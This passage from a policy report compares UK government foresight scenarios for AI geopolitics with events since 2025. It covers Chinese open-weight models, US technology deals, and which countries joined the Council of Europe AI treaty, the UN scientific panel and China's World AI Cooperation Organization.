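| Many open models | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Many open models, which criminals also use | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.7 | No |

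When there are few developers, inspectors have fewer places to look, so p is high. But rivals can't copy a closed model, so a lead is worth more. Open models lower p and make a lead worth less. They also lower S, because two governments that keep their promises still can't stop a criminal group from downloading a dangerous model. Openness could help or hinder an agreement, depending on which effect is largest.

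The 2023 axis also combined how tightly developers control access with how few developers there are, though these can vary independently. For example, ten companies in eight countries could each keep their models closed, or two companies could dominate the market while publishing everything.

There is some historical support for the experts' view in cases where several countries share control. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries that supplied nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began negotiating common export rules. There were few suppliers, and they included both main rivals. But the rules mostly restricted other countries' access to the technology, and many of them resented the rules. When a few countries control access to a technology, they may find it easiest to agree on keeping others out.

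In Take-Off, government control of developers isn't enough to bring about international cooperation either. The American and Chinese governments both have a firm hold on their leading developers, but they are in an arms race.

The market in Augmented Growth is less extreme, with several American companies in the lead and open-weight models that have partly caught up. Countries outside the frontier therefore have alternatives if an American supplier withdraws, which could give the US government more reason to bargain with them. GO-Science doesn't make this argument, but it fits the pattern in the scores. The 2023 judgement probably holds for enforcement but not for cooperation in general, especially when one country holds nearly all the advanced AI.

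### Why the Wild West expects blocs to stay apart

In the AI "Wild West" scenario, authoritarian states use their surveillance data to help develop the AI they sell. Other countries suspect this AI of spying, and it has different priorities and values built into it. Other blocs therefore stay apart from the democracies even if the democracies agree among themselves.

This combines distrust with disagreement, but the two would need different remedies. Countries can distrust each other over spying even if they share values, since democracies spy too. Inspections or local hosting might reduce that distrust. A disagreement about what AI should be allowed to do, such as whether the police may use it to identify protesters, would persist even if nobody spied.

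The espionage argument applies better to online services than to open-weight models. A foreign company that runs a chatbot receives what its users type, whereas someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer need not send anything back to its maker. The maker could still have hidden a weakness in the model that a user would find hard to detect.

Spies can also use AI from other countries. GO-Science cites a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers used Claude, a closed American model.

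In the Wild West scenario, Chinese-style products are one choice among many, and large British businesses and the public sector avoid them. In the Open Frontier scenario, Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe. China sets standards in practice in most regions through developers' use of its models and tools rather than through agreements between governments. Dependence on Chinese infrastructure also gives Beijing hard and soft power.

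In the Wild West, Western governments can't persuade other blocs to accept their rules, whereas in Open Frontier the other bloc could then largely ignore them. Open weights would limit other countries' dependence on China. It couldn't withdraw a model that Kenya or Brazil had already downloaded, although it could stop supplying improvements, cloud services and equipment.

### Chinese open-weight models since January 2025

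In the Wild West scenario, a turning point comes in 2025 when authoritarian states begin marketing capable, cheap AI products around the world. This was a good forecast. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, which GO-Science says cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent on training. Chinese companies have led in open-weight models since then.

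Unlike the advance in the scenario, DeepSeek's came mainly from more efficient training, and there is little sign that it depended on surveillance data. However, GO-Science describes the leading Chinese developers as effectively public-private partnerships, so the state is still involved.

Within weeks of the release, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, all citing risks to data or security. Microsoft and Amazon meanwhile offered the downloaded model on their own servers. Large businesses have been less cautious than the Wild West scenario assumed. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

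The evidence on values is more favourable to the scenario. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The department also writes the export controls, so the centre isn't a neutral judge. Still, a model's answers about Taiwan can clearly reflect the politics of the country that built it. It is less clear whether this makes treaties harder to agree, because the two governments disagreed about Taiwan long before these models existed.

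Open-weight models have also come close to closed ones. GO-Science cites a 2025 estimate that an equivalent open-weight model appears around three months after a closed one. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were still Chinese and still some months behind the best closed systems. How much such a gap matters depends on how fast AI is improving, for example in the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete.

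| Pace of progress | Open model three months behind | Open model 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles every seven months | Handles tasks about 74 per cent as long | Handles tasks about 17 per cent as long |
| Task length doubles every three months | Handles tasks half as long | Handles tasks less than 2 per cent as long |

GO-Science uses a seven-month doubling time as a general estimate, but the rise in task length between March 2024 and February 2026 implies a doubling about every three months. Transformation Economy has an 18-month gap, but the actual gap has been much closer to the one in Open Frontier. However, AI progress has not slowed as it does in Open Frontier.

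GO-Science also argues that a three-month gap still matters to states racing for the lead but hardly matters for the spread of AI through society. International rules that cover only the most capable closed systems would therefore soon be out of date. For example, a hacking ability that a company restricts in spring might be available to anyone by autumn.

### American suppliers and technology deals

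Most countries outside China still depend on American companies for the most capable AI and for the chips that run it. GO-Science puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors at 92 per cent. It also reports that only American or Chinese laboratories have the money, talent, power and infrastructure to develop general AI within five years. Some American models are open-weight, though, and the US government's AI plan of July 2025 encourages companies to release more of them.

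The United States has been turning this position into formal partnerships, which it calls technology prosperity deals. It signed one with Britain in September 2025 and others with Japan and South Korea the following month. The British deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. It is not legally binding and, under its terms, depends on progress with a wider trade deal between the two countries.

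That condition soon mattered, when American officials paused work on the British deal in December 2025, partly because of disputes over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. Judged by what happens when the weaker country refuses a request, this looks more like dependence than cooperation. The United States could delay something Britain wanted on AI to seek concessions on an unrelated subject, as in Transformation Economy, where trade imbalances limit Britain's bargaining power. But the pause didn't cut Britain off from American models or chips, so it was a much milder case.

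Such deals could also strengthen a bloc. A country that builds its data centres with American chips and trains its engineers on American software will find American standards the easiest to adopt, and a country that builds on Chinese models will find Chinese standards easier. Countries may therefore adopt their supplier's rules, whatever kind of government they have.

### Who joined what

If the Wild West scenario is right about values, democracies should tend to join the same international arrangements on AI, and authoritarian states different ones. If it is wrong, membership should be mixed or split along some other line. Four cases provide a rough test.

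| Arrangement | Some of those who took part | Some of those who did not | Did democracies and authoritarian states divide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel | China, Russia | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | China, India, the EU | Britain, the United States | No |
| UN vote on its scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 states in favour | The United States and Paraguay voted against | No |
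| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa | Every G7 country, every EU member, India | Partly |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty commits its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, Armenia and Albania signed in 2026, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The database gave no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU.

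This case fits the Wild West best, but it is the weakest test because a treaty about democracy was never likely to attract one-party states, and almost all the governments that negotiated it were democratic. The treaty also excludes national defence and doesn't require countries to apply it to national security work, so even its members haven't agreed on the uses of AI most likely to divide them from their rivals.

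Democracies were divided at the Paris summit. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration, while France, the EU, Canada, Japan and China signed it. If political values had decided the matter, Britain would probably have sided with France, the host. Canada and Japan also signed the Council of Europe's treaty at the summit.

The United Nations provides the clearest evidence against the Wild West claim. Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* records that on 26 August 2025 a single General Assembly resolution set up both a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting for governments and others. According to Minkara, who works at the UN's information centre in Washington, the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and other organisations,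 serve until February 2029 and will publish a yearly assessment of the evidence.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. No authoritarian power opposed the panel, and Britain did not join the United States in opposing it this time. Uruguay, a stable democracy, spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, and regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important subject.

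The American vote may have had more to do with the UN than with AI. The United Nations reported that, at a meeting in the previous session where delegates discussed the new panel, the United States was also the only country to oppose a text on UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The Global Dialogue is weak evidence about blocs, because every UN member can attend.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reported that no country had formally announced that it would join before then. The AI conference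 that opened in the city the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of those represented had not signed the agreement.

Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

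SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the most useful account of the membership in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It lists 37 members, more than half of which have authoritarian governments, including Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar. Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and Indonesia, which all hold competitive elections, also joined. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies with close technology ties to the United States, are not on the list.

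Wealth and ties to the United States therefore describe the split better than political systems do. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the world's population appears to be about 40 per cent on current figures, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

The organisation's purposes help to explain who joined. It will train people, share technology, match suppliers with customers and encourage members to build open-source AI together. These offers are attractive to governments with little AI of their own, whatever their politics. 曹 and 孙 reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation with developing countries. It has a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, but none of the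 main tasks SESEC lists involves inspecting AI systems or limiting military uses.

The Chinese-led organisation stresses national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, whereas the Council of Europe's treaty puts human rights first. The Wild West scenario is right that such differences in values make a single detailed rulebook unlikely, but it goes too far in suggesting that they sort countries into fixed camps.

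Several countries have joined institutions on both sides of the supposed divide. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's treaty on the day it opened for signature and later joined the Chinese-led organisation. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of that organisation and of the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the OECD and the G7. Georgia may be changing sides rather than balancing between them, since its government suspended talks on joining the EU in late 2024. Most of the others probably joined both because membership requires little of them and they would rather not choose.

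SESEC considers it an open question whether the Chinese-led organisation will produce real variety or result in members adopting Chinese standards in practice, as they do in Open Frontier. Membership lists are not enough to answer this, because governments sign the agreements but businesses and public services choose the models. Malaysia and Brazil both joined, and both host large data centres owned by American companies. An official could judge whether Open Frontier is arriving by finding out whose models run in those countries' hospitals, banks and ministries, and who could cut off the updates.
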